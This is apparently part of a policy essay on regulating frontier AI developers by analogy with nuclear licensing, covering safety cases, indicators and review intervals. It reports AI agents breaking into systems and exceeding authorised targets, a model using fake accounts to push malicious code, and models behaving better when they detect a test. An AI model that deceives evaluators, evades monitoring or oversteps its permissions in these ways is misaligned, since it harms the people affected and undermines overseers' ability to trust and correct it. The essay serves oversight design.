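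Good practice can develop under a licensing system. Britain licensed its first commercial reactors before it had much experience of running them. AI developers already have a starting point in the European code and AISI's templates. But learning on the job left safety gaps in the nuclear industry, where some Magnox stations ran for more than 20 years before inspectors insisted on a second way to shut them down. AI developers release new models far too quickly for that pace of learning to be acceptable. They may also agree on practices that suit them but do little for safety.

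A more serious objection is that the failure rates of AI models are unknown. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because they have tested many similar pumps, and a pump behaves the same whether or not it is observed. An AI model might behave differently when observed, so developers cannot simply count failures in tests and multiply the resulting rates, as analysts do in probabilistic safety analysis.

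Besides such numbers, nuclear engineers rely on design basis analysis, which starts by assuming that a fault has occurred. An AI developer could likewise assume that the model is hostile and ask whether restricted permissions, monitoring and isolation would still prevent severe harm. This approach is promising while people can understand and check what the model does, but it becomes weaker as models become too capable for people to oversee. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs in November, AISI said it was highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

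### Could a regulator challenge the case?

A safety case is of little use if the regulator cannot tell a good one from a bad one. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI, cites Japan before Fukushima as a warning. Research by Juraku and Sugawara, which it cites, found that the system there encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge", so serious problems persisted behind formal compliance.

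The gap in resources between a regulator and AI developers is smaller than total spending on AI suggests, because the regulator needs to examine only the most dangerous work of a few companies. Business Quarter reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, compared AISI's yearly budget of £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, a ratio of about £1 to £25,000.

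The Gemini review took about four person-months, which gives a rough idea of the staff a regulator would need. If five developers each submitted four cases a year, reviewing each case once at that rate would occupy about seven people full time. Barrett and colleagues covered only one kind of risk and had little discussion with the company, so a regulator's reviews would take far more effort. But even ten times the effort would require fewer than 70 people, compared with more than 600 at ONR. Developers could pay for the work, as nuclear licensees do.

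Expertise is a bigger obstacle than money. The regulator would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire, and keep their knowledge current. Britain has an advantage because AISI already employs specialists who test frontier models. Making AISI a regulator would give those specialists legal powers, but could make developers less willing to share information informally. A separate regulator that drew on AISI's advice might preserve that cooperation, though with some delay and duplication.

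### A model has no site boundary

ONR licenses one company to operate on one defined site, and the hazard mostly stays there. An AI developer might train a model in one country, improve it in another and sell access to it worldwide. A thief could copy the model's weights without removing anything, so the company might not notice the theft. A licence for AI would therefore have to apply to the company and its activities rather than a site, and its security conditions would matter as much as the fence and records do at a nuclear site.

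Most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged. Britain could license work on its own territory, including at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, and set conditions for selling access to British customers. It could not stop a foreign company from training a model or publishing the weights. Reynolds's fear that developers would withhold their products is reasonable if Britain acts alone, but the European Union already sets conditions on a much larger market. British conditions modelled on the European code would add less to a developer's costs than a separate system would. They would do nothing, however, about a dangerous model that somebody had already copied.

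## Indicators and review intervals for AI developers

A regulator of AI developers would have to decide what to measure between formal approvals, and how often to examine a developer's whole argument for safety. American reactor oversight could be a model for the measurements, and British periodic review for the full examinations.

A count of unplanned reactor shutdowns is useful because it means the same thing every quarter, engineers can calculate how a rising count affects the chance of core damage, and shutdowns are hard to hide from the grid operator. The table rates four possible AI indicators on the same three criteria.

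| Indicator | Stable meaning | Known link to harm | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Weak, because models soon reach the top of the scale | Moderate for hacking tests, weak for most others | Moderate if the questions stay secret |
| Results of behaviour tests | Weak if the model notices the test | Strong if the model behaves the same way in use | Weak |
| Incident counts | Weak, because the count depends on how hard the company looks | Strong for single incidents, weak for the total | Weak |
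| Time taken to find and fix faults | Fairly strong once the regulator defines a serious fault | Moderate | Moderate |

### Capability scores wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that the model solved the last problem no AI had yet solved later that month. A regulator that had based its thresholds on this test would have had little room to set higher ones after about 14 months.

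MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, remained useful for longer. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best score rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

A score can also depend on the software around the model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzles, with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with another. A regulator could require one setup, but customers could then build a better one and get abilities that the official score did not reflect.

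The link to harm is also weak. A model's skill at number theory is a poor guide to whether it can break into a hospital's computers, so a regulator would need tests of dangerous abilities. Such tests are hard to keep up to date. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

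*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) adds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and argues that this problem is worse for AI than for schools because test results feed directly into training. This claim is too strong for a test whose questions the developer never sees, although the developer can still train on similar tasks. A regulator could write secret questions and replace them often, but scores from different years would then be harder to compare.

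### Models that notice the test

Behaviour tests give a model an opportunity to do something it should not, and measure how often it does. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

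A result like this has an obvious link to harm if the model behaves the same way outside the test. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of AISI's test runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

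A model can consider that it might be in a test without letting this affect what it does. Anthropic tried to distinguish the two cases by examining the model's internal workings. It found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

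A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests one way to test whether a model behaves differently when told it is being evaluated. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In a task that offered a forbidden shortcut, it took the shortcut 34 per cent of the time. When the instructions also stated that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same addition lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

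The experiment took a couple of days and its author calls it tentative. But the gap between the two rates would probably be a better indicator than either rate alone, because it measures how far the other indicators can be trusted. The gap would stop being useful if a model recognised tests so well that the extra sentence gave it no new information.

Better test results are hard to interpret. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

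### Counting incidents

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. It published six in September, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October and rated two of them "critical", but it discovered and disclosed those two only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

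A developer that has published no cases may have safer agents than OpenAI, or may have searched less. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how the number of cases found can depend on the search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real companies' systems. It had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found the same four.

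The rate fell from three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, to four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. It fell by a factor of about 2,500 because Anthropic had searched much more material that was unlikely to contain incidents. Before it could compare companies, a regulator would have to set the definition of an incident and the method of searching. It would also have to avoid punishing companies that search thoroughly, a problem the NRC tried to address when it stopped counting some faults that operators find themselves.

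Existing rules set deadlines for reporting:

- Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health.
- California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
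- New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

These reporting deadlines generally start when the company learns of the problem, so a company that takes six months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

A regulator can learn more from a single incident than from the total number of incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

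### How long faults stay open

The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, a worrying delay of about seven months for a monitoring system. The time from incident to discovery is a good indicator because it measures the company's vigilance and does not depend on how the model behaves in a test. The time from discovery to repair is equally useful, as the long-overdue flood protection work at Sizewell B suggests.

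A company could improve its figures by giving faults a low rating or closing them too soon. Retraining may remove a fault from one version of a model, but the fault may reappear in the next. The regulator could require an independent retest before the company closes a serious fault, and restart the original clock if the fault returns.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three further indicators: how much AI research the company's AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures.

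In an early trial of outside checking, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). A regulator with a legal right of access could at least compare the full figures for several companies, even if it could not publish them.

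### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits for their models "based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its average *loss* over *N* pieces is

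loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's measure and that the company's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity cannot be below 1, so these numbers must be losses or use some other scale. Under the proposed limits, developers would promise not to pass a given level until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them.

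Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improved and developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of setting no limits.

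Perplexity has advantages as an indicator. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), it has tracked progress through several generations of models while other tests became obsolete. A developer can also measure it before the later stages of training, when there is still time to stop.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss ignores *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Anthropic's examples, with scores from the company's own index of general capability.

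| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the number, since it depends on how they organise training and format the text used for measurement. A company near the limit could choose a format that made its model look like a worse predictor. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage of training.

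Kaplan is right about perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". The two companies differ less than they appear to in the exchange, since Anthropic wants to combine general capability with measures of how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Perplexity would be harder to game if a regulator kept a secret set of texts and ran the same program on every model. Each company now uses its own program, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the numbers. Neither company has explained who would stop a developer that crossed a limit.

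### The reasons for ten years, applied to AI

The IAEA justifies its ten-year review interval by the changes likely to occur within a decade, but an AI developer goes through the same changes much sooner.

| Change at a reactor | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Equipment ages | A model's weights do not wear out, but outsiders keep finding ways round its safeguards |
| Modifications accumulate | New versions can appear every few months |
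| The plant runs in new ways | A customer can connect a model to new tools in a day |
| Staff and managers change | Perhaps as slowly as at a power station, but a fast-growing company may change sooner |
| The neighbourhood changes | Millions of people or many other programs may come to rely on a model within months |
| Standards and science advance | Standards are still at an early stage and likely to change quickly |
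| Operators learn from experience and from accidents elsewhere | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed incidents within a few months of each other in 2026 |

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, about ten weeks after version 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). At that rate, more than 50 versions would be released between ten-yearly reviews. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, so a review interval that suits developers now may soon be too long.

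The interval between reviews also has a lower limit, because a company needs time to act on one before the next begins. The outside review of the Gemini safety case took three months and covered only one kind of risk, so a full review of a company every quarter would leave no time for improvements. A review about once a year seems reasonable, with earlier reviews when something important changes.

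### What current rules require

| Rules | Regular review | What prompts an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company's safety framework every 12 months, and reports on its most capable models every six months, with exceptions | Grounds to think that the company's case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| SB 53 | The framework every year, and normally a summary of risks from internal use every three months | A new or substantially modified model needs a new report |
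| Anthropic's policy of February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months | Significant new models |
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | The framework every year | A large gain in ability, or a significant change in how people use a model |

AI developers therefore already work to much shorter intervals than nuclear licensees. But the yearly reviews mostly cover the framework, which is the company's procedure, and many of the other reports cover a single model. A company could pass both kinds of review without anyone checking whether all its models, staff and safeguards are safe in combination. A nuclear reviewer makes the equivalent check in the global assessment. Anthropic's risk reports come closest to such a check, but the company writes them under a policy it can change. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to the thresholds, the review process and the dates each report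 covers.

### Reviews triggered by events

Developers have tried to define a capability trigger in numbers. Their early frameworks used *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in method. OpenAI planned new tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold and Google DeepMind at every sixfold. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, these triggers would first require tests after about four, seven and nine months respectively. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months, which would catch gains from later training that added little computation.

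An incident is a clearer trigger. After agents in one of its tests acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It committed to tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of its test design. It resumed most of the work about two months later, once it had made these changes (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face break-in. AISI's pause is the better model for a regulator because AISI published its conditions for restarting before it restarted.

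Changes of use are easier to miss. A model that was safe as a chatbot may be dangerous once it can run programs or edit the company's training code. In all four Anthropic incidents, a testing partner had mistakenly connected Claude to the internet while telling it that it was in a simulation. Nobody had decided to change the conditions, so a rule that relied on the company to announce such changes would not have led to a review. A yearly review gives somebody a reason to look for changes that have not triggered a separate review.

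### Safety cases that update themselves

At the end of 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a *dynamic safety case* for frontier AI, borrowing from a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. The developer links each claim in its argument to an indicator and a limit. Software monitors the indicators and flags every claim that a new result undermines. People then decide whether to repair the argument or stop the activity.

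For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot break into a well-defended network, and cite a success rate below 5 per cent on a set of tests as evidence. If the next version succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the software flags the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. This is faster than rereading the whole case, but the software can only check claims that somebody has linked to the right measurement.

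Companies have begun to do something similar by hand. Anthropic's August risk report consists of numbered claims, such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicates that Anthropic updated its alignment risk assessment for Mythos 5.2 by describing what had changed.

Updating a safety case by assessing only what has changed since the last version saves a lot of work. But five small increases in risk can each look acceptable compared with the previous version, even if the total increase is not. This weakness led the IAEA to want periodic reviews. Someone should therefore rebuild the argument from scratch at intervals.

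### A combined design

A regulator could use indicators to direct its attention and reviews to test the whole argument.

| Layer | When | What the regulator examines | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Monthly | Agent activity without monitoring, age of serious faults, the gap between announced and unannounced tests, dangerous abilities | Crossing a published threshold leads to a set response, from questions to a pause |
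| Triggered review | After a jump in ability, a serious incident or a change of use | The claims affected | The developer repairs the argument before going further |
| Full review | Yearly | The whole safety case, current standards and all open faults together | Dated improvements, and a decision on whether the case supports another year |

Suppose a developer's safety case assumes that monitors miss no more than 1 per cent of what its agents do, and one month the figure is 3 per cent. Inspectors find that a new research team has been running agents outside the monitored system, and the developer brings those agents back under monitoring. At the yearly review, assessors notice that the team handling alerts has also lost half its staff, and that the latest model behaves much better when told it is in a test. Each problem had seemed manageable alone, but together they mean that the developer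 can no longer claim its monitoring would catch sabotage.

Existing proposals cover parts of this design. Cârlan and colleagues linked indicators to the safety case, Anthropic has suggested indicators that outsiders would check, and the EU code combines regular reports with triggers. No published proposal seems to join all three layers and also bind the regulator to predetermined responses, as the NRC's Action Matrix does. In Britain, AISI is developing best practice with companies and is not seeking to impose requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

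### Cost and false reassurance

The regulator's costs look manageable, since reviewing a handful of developers would probably take far fewer people than ONR employs. The burden on developers would be greater, mainly because reviews would delay releases and take up the time of safety researchers who could otherwise be making models safer. OpenAI said that it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, which is a reason to apply the same rules to every leading developer and exempt small ones.

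A more serious objection is that indicators can give false reassurance. Davis-Besse's indicators were green while acid was eating through its reactor lid, and indicators could be even less reliable for an AI model that tries to deceive its evaluators. A regulator could reduce the danger by keeping the full yearly review and a minimum level of inspection however good the indicators are. It should also pay inspectors to look for problems that no indicator covers.

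The yearly review adds protection beyond the monthly indicators only if the two can fail independently. If both rely on tests that the model recognises as tests, a dangerous model can pass both. The review should therefore give most weight to evidence that the model cannot easily influence, such as who has access to its weights, what permissions its agents have and whether the safeguards would still work against a hostile model.
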